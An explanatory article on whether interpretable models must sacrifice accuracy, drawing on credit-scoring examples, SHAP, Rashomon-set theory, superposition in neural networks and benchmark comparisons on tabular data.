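# The trade-off between performance and interpretability in large pre-trained models, and the case for human-centred design

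## What performance and interpretability mean, and what large pre-trained models changed

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model reaches its outputs. Performance is how well the model does its task. Depending on the task, researchers measure performance by the share of correct answers, the quality of a ranking, the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), or prediction loss, which measures how badly a model guesses the next piece of a text. Many people believe that interpretability and performance conflict, so that a more interpretable model must perform worse.

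The belief in this trade-off matters most in high-stakes settings, where an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income or rights. A hospital or lender that accepts the belief can use it to justify using a model that nobody on its staff understands. Large pre-trained models have made the belief harder to test. A developer trains such a model once, on very broad data, and other people then apply it to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the most familiar example, but developers now also pre-train models for tables of records.

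### One loan application, three kinds of model

Suppose a lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to repay. The simplest tool for the job is a scoring rule, also called a risk score: a short list of yes-or-no conditions, each worth a few points, and a table that turns the total into a probability. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, describe an algorithm that learns such rules from data within minutes. Each condition carries a whole number of points between −5 and 5, and the risk follows from the total:

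P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(points + w₀)/m))

Here w₀ is a constant and m is a scaling number, and the algorithm chooses both. The finished rule fits on an index card. Doctors have long used rules of this kind, such as CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a past stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older.

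Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a lending model that is similar to the scoring rule but somewhat more complex. They used about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit from the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), with 23 features (recorded facts) per applicant. One feature is an "external risk estimate", which is higher for safer borrowers. An applicant with an estimate of 33 falls below all four of the model's cut-offs (64, 71, 76 and 81) and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 points. The model then subtracts 1.094, as it does for everyone with a recorded estimate, which leaves 1.799. It adds up points like these within groups of related features and combines the group scores into an overall risk.

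The applicant can check that sum by hand, and she can check whether 33 is the right number. She can also work out that raising her estimate to 60 would change nothing, because she would still be below every cut-off, but raising it to 65 would lower her risk by 0.782 points.

A tree ensemble is much harder to follow. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about the applicant, and an ensemble combines many of them. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) trained one with LightGBM, a standard program that builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, with 21 features each. The settings allowed up to 10,000 trees, each with up to 63 end points. Any single question in a tree is readable ("is the income above this amount?"), but nobody can keep the sum of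 thousands of trees in mind.

The researchers therefore used SHAP, a method that divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, to see what drove the predictions. The most important feature was LendingClub's own sub-grade for the loan, at 0.062, compared with 0.026 for annual income. SHAP also showed an odd pattern in the ensemble, where a higher interest rate went with a higher predicted chance of repayment. A loan officer would learn from this that something needs investigating, but would not learn what the problem is.

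The same team then wrote the 21 values out as text and asked three small language models, none of them trained on the loan records, for a probability and a brief explanation. When the researchers asked the models how each feature affects repayment, some answers did not match SHAP, even though the models' plain-English explanations look like the most interpretable output. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, described the ratio of debt to income as a negative factor, but SHAP showed that at high ratios, more debt raised the model's estimate of repayment. An applicant could therefore read that her debts had counted against her when they had actually raised her estimate. SHAP is itself an estimate, based here on 250 loans and four random orderings of the features per loan, so the mismatch suggests that the explanations may be unreliable but does not prove it.

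AlMarri and colleagues measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen defaulted one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The tree ensemble scored 0.73 and the language models 0.67, 0.65 and 0.61, so the most opaque models were also the worst at ranking loans on this task. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the three tested were small models from 2024 and were given no examples, while the ensemble had learned from some 317,000 loans.

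### Models people can read and explanations that come afterwards

AlMarri and colleagues call the tree ensemble a transparent baseline. But *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) lists boosted trees, the family the ensemble belongs to, among the complex classifiers that simpler models could replace. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and the best-known critic of opaque models in high-stakes settings, does not think a single definition of interpretability is possible, because what counts depends on the field. For tables of records, a good proxy is often sparsity, the use of few features, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. In other fields sparsity is not relevant. Interpretability therefore has no unit, which makes it hard to say how much interpretability is traded for a given amount of accuracy.

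Researchers more or less agree on the distinction between an intrinsically interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation. An intrinsically interpretable model has a computation that a person can read. The scoring rule is the simplest example, since the model consists of its points. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate method, such as SHAP, produces after training. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test: interpretability is intrinsic if the readable parts are used to compute the output, so that changing them changes it. Changing the points for a missed payment changes the applicant's estimated risk, but editing the wording of a SHAP report does not.

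A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about what the model computes. Its fidelity is how closely it matches that computation. Even when each explanation is accurate, a person may not understand what they mean together. Chen and colleagues give the example of a consumer whose credit-score notice lists her low credit use as a strength and having fewer than five open accounts as a possible risk. Both may reflect the score correctly, but she still does not know whether to open another account.

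### From Breiman's grades to DARPA's curve

The belief that performance and interpretability conflict is older than large pre-trained models. Its classic statement is *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), by the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of the decision-tree method CART. Breiman divided his profession into two cultures. The data-modelling culture, to which he thought 98% of statisticians belonged, assumes a simple mechanism behind the data, such as a linear equation, and estimates its parameters. The algorithmic culture treats the mechanism as unknown and judges a model only by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman wanted statisticians to move towards the algorithmic culture, although he thought they would lose simplicity by doing so, because in prediction accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict".

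Breiman illustrated the conflict with school grades, giving a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. After he showed some Colorado judges a tree of the causes of trial delays, he heard one remark that he had always known a certain district was dragging its feet. He gave a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets, but the margins varied widely. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% in predicting diabetes. Breiman advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

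Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman's single trees all came from CART, a 1984 program that chooses its questions by rules of thumb, without searching for the best tree as a whole. A mediocre tree from CART therefore does not rule out a good one, and modern computers can find much better trees.

Fifteen years after Breiman's paper, a chart of the conflict appeared in a 2016 call for proposals from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military and was planning a programme on explainable AI. The chart had performance on one axis and explainability on the other. Deep learning was at the top for performance and near the bottom for explainability, decision trees were at the opposite end, and the other methods fell along a slope between them. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence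 Program*, a 2019 account by Gunning and Aha, who were both involved in the programme, reprints the chart to illustrate an "inherent tension" but calls it "notional". *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by a later programme manager, Turek, also calls it "notional" and dates the methods on it to about 2016. DARPA used the chart to ask researchers for methods that would be easier to explain and still perform well.

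Many readers took the curve for a finding, and Rudin attacked this reading in a 2019 journal paper. She pointed out that the curve was not based on data and that its axes had no units. It was unclear what comparison could have produced it, since comparing a tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would hardly be fair. She also thought it misleading to assume a single fixed data set. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1%. But being able to read the model let her team find and correct mistakes in the data, and accuracy rose.

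Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as income, age or the number of late payments, and she did not claim that a trade-off never occurs. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an early description of the home-equity model, likewise reports that most algorithms perform almost equally well on lending data when every feature makes sense by itself. Rudin also worked on that model, so the two statements are not independent. Her explanation relies on the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given class that perform almost as well as the best one. Some of these models are likely to be simple.

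### What pre-training changed

A language model has no such features to start from. Its input is text, which a program splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every vector, partly by drawing on the other tokens. The model then converts the last layer's output into a probability for every token that might come next.

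What each layer adds depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The models in the loan test have between 7 and 9 billion. Pre-training sets them. A computer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the token that actually follows, and nudges all the parameters so as to make that token a little more probable next time. The measure of error is the prediction loss:

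loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token)

where N is the number of tokens and p the probability that the model gave to the right one. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2); at one quarter the loss would be 1.39. Lower is better. The loan-test models went through this process on 8 to 18 trillion tokens each.

The training procedure does not reward a readable result, and the result is not readable. There is usually no single neuron (one unit of the network) for debt and another for income. Networks store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. "Feature" here means a pattern in the network's internal activity, rather than a column in a lender's table, and someone has to discover the pattern before anyone can name it.

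The inputs to image and language models therefore do not meet the condition that Rudin attached to her claim. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, and a word such as "interest" can mean different things in two sentences. Rudin grants that very complex neural networks now dominate work on images and language. Evidence about whether a readable model can match a tree ensemble on loan records does not settle whether one could match these networks in those areas, or vice versa.

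Pre-training also meant that a model was no longer tied to one task. A lender can fit a scoring rule to its own loans and replace it the next year. A language model uses the same parameters for thousands of tasks, from drafting letters to writing code to estimating the risk of default, and no short set of rules could cover them all. If a developer restricts the model's form to make it easier to read, the restriction affects every use, including the many in which nobody needs to follow the computation. Few of the organisations that use such a model could afford to train a more readable one.

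How far a person can follow a large pre-trained model depends partly on their access to it, which was not true of a model written on an index card. AlMarri and colleagues could download the parameters of their three models and run them on their own machines. Many users can reach a model only through an interface, where they can vary the text they send and see how the output changes. Sometimes they can also read a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Unlike the developer, they cannot examine the model's internal activity.

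### Three forms of cost, four views

What people give up for interpretability, the interpretability cost, can take the form of accuracy, computing power or fidelity.

Breiman and DARPA had in mind a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. In a language model, this trade-off can arise when a designer forces the computation through a layer of concepts that people have named, such as "late payments", and useful information that fits none of the names is lost. Gao and colleagues report that models built to be transparent long lacked the power for complex language tasks, though they think recent designs have narrowed the gap.

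Interpretability may require extra computing power in training, if a readable design learns more slowly, or in producing the explanation. In the loan test, SHAP needed about 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 runs of the language model to explain one decision: four random orderings, 21 features plus one, and five typical loans for comparison. By the same formula, explaining the response to a 1,000-token document, with each token counted as a feature, would take about 20,000 runs.

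Fidelity is the easiest of the three to overlook, because an unfaithful explanation can still read well. A lender that keeps its opaque model and adds post-hoc explanations loses no accuracy and may spend little on computing, but the reasons it gives applicants may not be quite the real reasons for its decisions.

Designers can often reduce one drawback by accepting another. Fewer SHAP runs save computing power but make the estimate rougher. Some designs let information bypass the layer of named concepts through a side channel, which recovers accuracy, but the concepts then no longer account for the whole prediction. A report that a model became interpretable "at no loss of accuracy" may therefore leave out most of the drawbacks.

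People who have thought about this trade-off tend towards one of four views. Some accept opacity if a model performs better and has a good record in testing. Others, most prominently Rudin, consider the conflict between performance and interpretability largely a myth, at least for the kinds of data used in most high-stakes decisions. A third group would follow Breiman's advice to train the best model first and explain it later, with ever better tools for looking inside it. Advocates of human-centred design would start with what the model's users, and the people it affects, need to understand and do, then choose the model and the explanation to fit.

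## What theory says about whether interpretability must cost accuracy

Breiman argued from ten data sets, and DARPA illustrated the trade-off with a sketch. Statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model fitted to a sample will do on new cases, allows a more general answer. Performance here means accuracy on new cases or, equivalently, the error rate, known as risk.

### Interpretability as a constraint

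Suppose a lender lists every model it could use and marks the ones its loan officers can follow. The marked models are a subset of the list, so the best of them cannot be more accurate than the best model on the whole list. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, built a formal treatment on this observation. They did not try to define interpretability. They assumed only that someone can answer yes or no for each model, and then asked what happens when a learning program may choose only among the models with a yes. If H is the set of all models, H_I the interpretable ones and R(h) the probability that model h gets a new case wrong, then

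min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

The inequality is about the best models that exist, and the lender does not know which those are. It has a sample of past loans, and it picks the model that makes the fewest errors on that sample. The risk of the model it picks has two parts:

risk of chosen model = (lowest risk in the class) + (risk of chosen model − lowest risk in the class)

The lowest risk in the class is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data. The rest of a trained model's risk is the estimation error, which arises because a finite sample contains chance patterns and a flexible class contains models that fit them (overfitting). Restricting the class can never reduce the approximation error, but it often reduces the estimation error.

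In an invented example, the best possible model errs on 14% of new loan applicants and the best interpretable model on 15%. With few past loans to learn from, the lender's model might have an error rate 4 points above the best in the large class, but only 1 point above the best in the small, interpretable class. The interpretable model would then be more accurate, with 16% error rather than 18%. With a hundred times as many loans, those gaps might shrink to 0.4 and 0.1 points, which would make the interpretable model less accurate, at 15.1% error compared with 14.4%.

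The tenfold shrinkage follows a standard bound. Up to a constant, the estimation error is at most

√((d + log(1/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of training cases, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is (the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way). The interpretable class never has a larger d than the full class, so the restriction helps most when data are scarce. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that enforcing interpretability can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it, and that the conflicting reports in the literature do not contradict one another. They add a complication: if the large class contains a nearly perfect model, its error can fall in proportion to 1/m, which is much faster than 1/√m. The small class then loses its advantage sooner.

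A constraint can also increase the computation needed to learn a model. Consider a rule of the form "flag the applicant if (A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", where each of the three groups can be any length. A person can read such a rule, but no fast algorithm can reliably find a good one unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false. The rule can be rewritten as a list of conditions joined by "and", each of the form "A or C or E". This version gives the same answers and a fast algorithm can learn it, although it needs more data. But with 23 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 46³, or 97,336, possible conditions of this form, and the resulting list may be too long for anyone to follow. The hardness result concerns the worst case, however, and Rudin reports that current programs find accurate, sparse decision trees within seconds or minutes, even on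 large data sets.

A yes-or-no judgement of whether a model is interpretable ignores cases where one person can follow the model and another cannot, or where the model is clear about some applicants and obscure about others. The argument also does not cover post-hoc explanations, which do not restrict the choice of model.

### Many good models, some of them simple

A small class is no handicap if it happens to contain a good model. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a philosophical study of trade-offs in machine learning, states the condition exactly: accuracy and interpretability conflict when no interpretable model exists within the set of accurate ones. That set is the Rashomon set. Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. For a class of models F and a tolerance θ,

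Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

where L(f) is the error of model f on the training data and f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error. With θ = 0.01, the set holds every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argued that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. One version of their argument draws the "simple" models at random from a larger class of complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good enough to belong to the Rashomon set, and 526 models are drawn, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. If only 0.1% were good, the simple class would need 5,156 members for a similar guarantee. In practice nobody obtains interpretable models at random, and the three researchers call the example artificial.

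Their more realistic version uses the distance between models instead of chance. They treat models as points in a space, where two models are close if they make similar predictions. They assume that a small move in this space changes the error only a little, and that every good complex model has a simple model nearby. Decision trees, for example, can approximate smooth curves by steps. Under these assumptions, a Rashomon set with room for several separate balls of models must contain at least as many simple models as balls.

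The theory relies heavily on the assumption that simple models lie close to the good complex ones. If the simple models are all clustered in one part of the model space, even a very large Rashomon set can miss them. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this case and acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest looking instead at whether many different learning methods perform about equally well on a data set. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is probably worth searching for an interpretable model.

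Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, commented on Breiman's paper in 2001. In the comment, which Rudin quotes, he reported that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on the test sample. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that the Fair Isaac case was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

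It is hard to establish that two models perform equally well. Suppose a simple model and a complex one, built for the same yes-or-no task, are both near 85% accuracy on the same 1,000 test cases but disagree on 100 of them. Only those 100 cases affect the difference in accuracy. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be right in any disagreement, and the standard error of the difference is √100 / 1,000, or one percentage point. If the complex model is right in 55 of the disagreements and the simple one in 45, the measured gap is one point, but the data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about one point in the simple model's favour to three points in the complex model's favour.

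A lender therefore could not tell a small gap from no gap without more data; halving the standard error would take 4,000 cases. This should make readers equally wary of the tables Rudin remembers from her early career, full of tiny improvements for each new algorithm, and of reports that a simple model lost no accuracy. A real gap of one percentage point would mean 1,000 more wrong predictions for every 100,000 applicants.

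### Why noise favours simple models

The lottery and the distance argument both assume a large Rashomon set. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why such sets are common in lending, medicine and criminal justice. They use "noise" to mean randomness in the outcome itself. For example, two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses her job.

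In their explanation, noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so models fitted to one sample do worse on another. The analyst notices this on held-out data and moves to a simpler class of models. A larger fraction of the models in that class are good, so the analyst may be able to pick one that is simpler still.

Noise also narrows the gap between models' error rates. Suppose two models err on 10% and 15% of cases, and chance then flips one outcome in five. The first model now errs on 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26% of cases and the second on 29%. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, so with a tolerance of four points the second model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

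The experiments support this argument. On four real data sets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as the researchers added noise. When they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 data sets, the total number of good trees of limited depth rose on average. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on such experiments and that they lack tight theoretical bounds. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a later paper from the same group, stresses that the argument applies even if a complicated process produced the data, because noise would hide much of the detail and an analyst who tried to recover it would overfit.

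Rudin's claim that there is no necessary trade-off rests on this work and has two conditions. The outcomes must be noisy enough for many good models to exist, and the class of simple models must be able to represent the complex class well. By "simple" she means models that fit on a sheet of paper, including optimised trees and additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. The term is not limited to linear equations, in which the risk of reoffending, for example, would have to rise or fall at a constant rate with age.

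### Whether the argument reaches language

Rudin does not extend the claim to language or vision, which she calls non-noisy problems because the input determines the answer. For example, a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. She writes that complex networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems because they cannot.

Her distinction fits some uses of language models better than others. Checking whether a contract contains a certain clause involves little noise. But pre-training means predicting the next token, which is partly random. Hundreds of words could follow "the applicant works as a", so no model can reach a loss of zero. Yet nobody has found a simple model that comes close to a large network at this task, which suggests that noise alone isn't enough for a simple model to do well.

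The second condition seems to fail. A table of how often each word follows the preceding two words is readable line by line, but it cannot use a fact from the previous page. Two networks trained from different random starting points may reach nearly the same loss with quite different parameters. A Rashomon set of language models may well be large, then, but as far as anyone knows, all its members are opaque.

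Scarce data is the other reason to expect a simple model to do well, but it also matters less in pre-training. The small models in AlMarri and colleagues' loan test had at least 880 training tokens per parameter. Parameter count is only a rough guide to a network's flexibility, but with that much text, a smaller class of models would probably reduce estimation error only slightly, and its approximation error would be noticeable.

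A simple model of language may still be possible. As with Breiman's CART trees, the failure of the models people have tried does not rule out a better one. Many high-stakes tasks also combine the two kinds of problem. Loan repayment is noisy, so a short rule may predict it about as well as anything can. But if the facts the rule needs are in an applicant's letters, someone or something must extract them first.

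### Why an opaque network can be efficient

Work on superposition suggests why networks that predict language well are hard to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data in which they knew every feature. Each network had to compress many features into fewer internal numbers and then recover them. A feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

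Two terms govern what a network learns in the simplest case, where every operation is linear:

loss ≈ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second sum, which the researchers call interference, runs over pairs of different features and rises when their directions overlap. In a linear network, interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. The balance changes when the network also replaces negative outputs with zero, as most real networks do in some form.

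When two features must share one neuron, a network can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If the first feature has the value 0.7 and the second is absent, the neuron holds 0.7, and the network correctly reads off 0.7 and 0. If only the second is present, at 0.4, the neuron holds −0.4, and the network correctly reads off 0 and 0.4. If both are present at these values, the neuron holds 0.3, and the network reads off 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

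Suppose each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. A neuron devoted to the first feature misses the second on 5% of inputs. The shared neuron fails only when both are active, which happens on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. Sharing produces a twentieth of the failures, but it gives the neuron two meanings.

The trained networks behaved much like this. When features were usually active, a network with five features and two dimensions gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks could also compute with overlapping features. In one test, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. A solution that gave each feature its own two neurons would need 200. When the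 features were rare enough, the network learned a useful approximation in which every neuron helped compute many features.

Superposition therefore suggests that making a network interpretable would mainly require more computing power, rather than a loss of accuracy. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition noisily simulates a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. The larger network would be easier to interpret and need not be less accurate, but training and running it would take more computing power. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that networks with one meaning per neuron had been difficult to build, and that success might take orders of magnitude more computing power. Developers have since tried to achieve this by training language models in which most weights are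 zero.

Superposition also makes a trained network harder to interpret. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the resulting stray connections a central issue for anyone who wants to move from explaining one output to understanding the whole model. A researcher who knew all the feature directions could still, in principle, separate the overlapping features.

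It is uncertain how far the toy results apply to large models. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, likewise advises reading the diagram of when superposition appears as a conceptual map, not a theorem about every layer of every model. Real features may also be more complex than the toy ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites findings that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

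### Attempts to dissolve the trade-off

In the draft paper *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability often disappears when the developer specifies well where and for what purpose people will use the model. They say a real trade-off exists only if the two goals cannot both be met and the choice between them is hard because neither option is better in every relevant respect. With a good specification, they argue, often either some model achieves both goals or one option is clearly better as a way of gaining knowledge. They disagree with the many philosophers of machine learning who hold that choosing between accuracy and interpretability requires a moral or social judgement.

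A hospital that only needs to sort scans may have good reason to prefer the more accurate model, but its doctors will still be unable to follow how the model reaches its outputs. Grote and Buchholz's argument is most useful as a warning against discussing the trade-off in the abstract. *Disciplining Deliberation* makes the compatible point that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake, so what they lose without it depends on what they wanted it for.

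In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the trade-off is "an artefact of model design". They assume a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and set three requirements. The model must use each concept as the user does, so that enlarging an apple raises its score for "size". Its output must depend only on the shared concepts, so that changing the picture's background does not affect it. The model must also combine the concepts in a way the user can work through, such as a weighted sum. A designer can penalise violations during training or build the requirements into the model's structure.

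The constraint argument applies again if the output must depend only on shared concepts, because the model cannot use anything the vocabulary leaves out. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add a residual, which carries information the concepts miss. They isolate the interpretable part from the residual and try to preserve interpretable properties in the combined model. They report that language models built on the theory match equivalent opaque ones.

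How readable the result is depends on how much of the prediction passes through the residual. The theory allows a weighted sum whose weights depend on the remaining information u:

output = a(u) × concept + b(u)

For any fixed u, the output is a straight line in the concept, with slope a(u) and intercept b(u), which satisfies the requirement of a workable combination. But if a(u) is zero, the concept has no effect and the output is just b(u), which may be as opaque as any neural network. That requirement is therefore not enough by itself, and interpretability also depends heavily on the separation from the residual. Barbiero and colleagues show that accuracy and a readable component can coexist in one model, but a user who wants to follow a particular prediction would still need to know how much of it came from the readable component.

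### The size of the cost

None of these theories gives the amount of accuracy a real system would lose by being interpretable. In Dziugaite and colleagues' account, that amount depends on the lowest risk in each class of models, which nobody can calculate without knowing the process that produces the data. The general bounds on estimation error are too loose to help. For a class with a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 training cases, the bound is about ten percentage points, ignoring its constant, while the disputed gaps in accuracy are often one or two. Semenova and colleagues also point out that an analyst can observe the Rashomon set only for the data in hand, never for new cases.

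Researchers therefore have to train both interpretable and opaque models and compare them. Even then, they measure only the gap between the best models they found. A better search for simple models could narrow that gap, as happened with decision trees after CART, and a better opaque model could widen it.

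## Comparisons on tabular records: simple models, tree ensembles and pre-trained models

Many high-stakes decisions use tabular data. A hospital keeps a row for each patient, with columns for age, diagnoses and laboratory results, and a lender keeps a row for each loan. Courts that use risk scores rely on columns such as age and past convictions. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) calls the table the most common data format in clinical practice. Tables are also common in public policy. Data Science for Social Good, which applies machine learning to policy problems, lists about 80 projects, and *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports that at least 75% of them used tables.

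Rudin claims that an interpretable model need not be less accurate when the input features are meaningful by themselves, as the columns of a table usually are. The claim is also easiest to test on tables, because researchers have hundreds of public ones and can train every kind of model on each.

### Models that add up curves

A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points of a scoring rule with curves:

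log(p / (1 − p)) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the probability of default, f₀ is a constant, and each other term is a curve that depends on a single feature, such as income. The left-hand side is the log-odds of default, which is zero when default and repayment are equally likely. If every curve is a straight line, the model is a logistic regression.

A loan officer can read a prediction by looking up each of the applicant's values on its curve and adding the results to f₀. In an invented example, f₀ is −2.0. The applicant's income adds 0.3, her ratio of debt to income adds 0.5, her two late payments add 0.9, and her ten years with one employer subtract 0.4. The total is −0.7, which means a probability of default of 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or about 33%. If the curve for late payments is at −0.3 for people who have none, the same applicant without late payments would have a total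 of −1.9 and a risk of about 13%. The model computes its prediction from these contributions, so the officer doesn't need a method such as SHAP to estimate them. The officer can also inspect a whole curve before anyone applies, which is how researchers caught a dangerous pattern in a model of pneumonia risk.

An explainable boosting machine is a generalized additive model that learns its curves from many small trees. It builds the trees one after another, as LightGBM does, but each tree uses only one feature. The program fits a small tree to the remaining errors using income alone, adds a small fraction of that correction to the model, then does the same with late payments and each of the other features, going through the list many times. At the end, it adds up the trees for each feature to give one step-shaped curve. A person therefore has only one curve per feature to read, even though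 the model may contain thousands of trees.

The restriction also limits what the model can express. If a high debt ratio is dangerous only for people with irregular incomes, adding a debt curve to an income curve cannot capture that. An explainable boosting machine can add terms for a few pairs of features, and a person can read each term as a coloured grid. An ordinary tree ensemble can combine five or six features at once.

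Additive models are harder to follow than a rule that fits on an index card. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, groups explainable boosting machines with linear regression as models whose parts a person can read one at a time, and puts decision trees among models that a person can work through as a whole. An additive model can have a curve for each column, so a hospital table with 74 columns could produce 74 curves. When two features rise and fall together, such as income and loan size, training can divide their joint effect between the two curves in several ways, so either curve may mislead someone who looks at it alone.

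### Simple models against forests and boosted trees

Researchers at INSEAD, a business school, and the University of Antwerp compared models on 90 public data sets with a yes-or-no outcome. The readable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven leaves, rules or coefficients. The opaque models were random forests, support vector machines and neural networks with one hidden layer, plus any trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 such elements. The researchers measured performance mainly by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags.

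The best opaque model beat the best readable one on 62 of the 90 data sets (69%). The margin was small on most data sets and very large on a few, and on a few others the readable model won easily. A popular account of the work, INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, reports that a readable model could be used "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the data sets, which gives nearly the opposite impression. Both can be true only if the popular account counts small losses as no loss, and it gives no threshold for that, so the researchers' own count is safer to rely on.

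Their design could have biased the result in either direction. They did not test additive models, which might have narrowed the gap, or boosted trees, which might have widened it. They also chose the best opaque model and the best readable model by their scores on the test data, which gives the group with more candidates more chances of a lucky score. Each data set had up to six opaque candidates but only three readable ones.

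The same researchers trained readable models to imitate the best opaque one. They replaced the outcomes in the training data with the opaque model's predictions and fitted a small tree, rule list or regression to those. These imitations did slightly better on average than readable models trained on the real outcomes, perhaps because the opaque model had filtered out some noise. The improvement came from the data sets where an opaque model was best, and there was no significant difference on the others.

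Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated a newer generation of additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes their comparison as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. It also criticises most earlier comparisons for averaging over many data sets without studying how performance changes with the data. That criticism matters because, as the INSEAD and Antwerp results show, the performance gap can be small on most data sets but very large on a few, and a hospital has to know which kind it has.

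### Policy data, and what people understood

Bell and colleagues studied two policy problems in more detail. They used 1,044 records of Portuguese school students to predict who would fail, so that a school could offer tutoring. They also used 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to inspect. For each problem, they trained three opaque tree ensembles and four readable models.

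The best ensemble, built with the boosted-tree program XGBoost, had an overall accuracy of 0.89 on both problems, and logistic regression had 0.88, a difference of less than 0.01 before rounding. But the school could tutor only a quarter of its students, and the assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses, so the researchers also measured precision among the 25% of cases that each model ranked highest. On the student data, XGBoost and logistic regression tied at 0.77. On the housing data, XGBoost reached 0.85 and the best readable model, a decision tree, reached 0.78. Using the tree instead of XGBoost would send about 70 more of every 1,000 inspections to the wrong houses.

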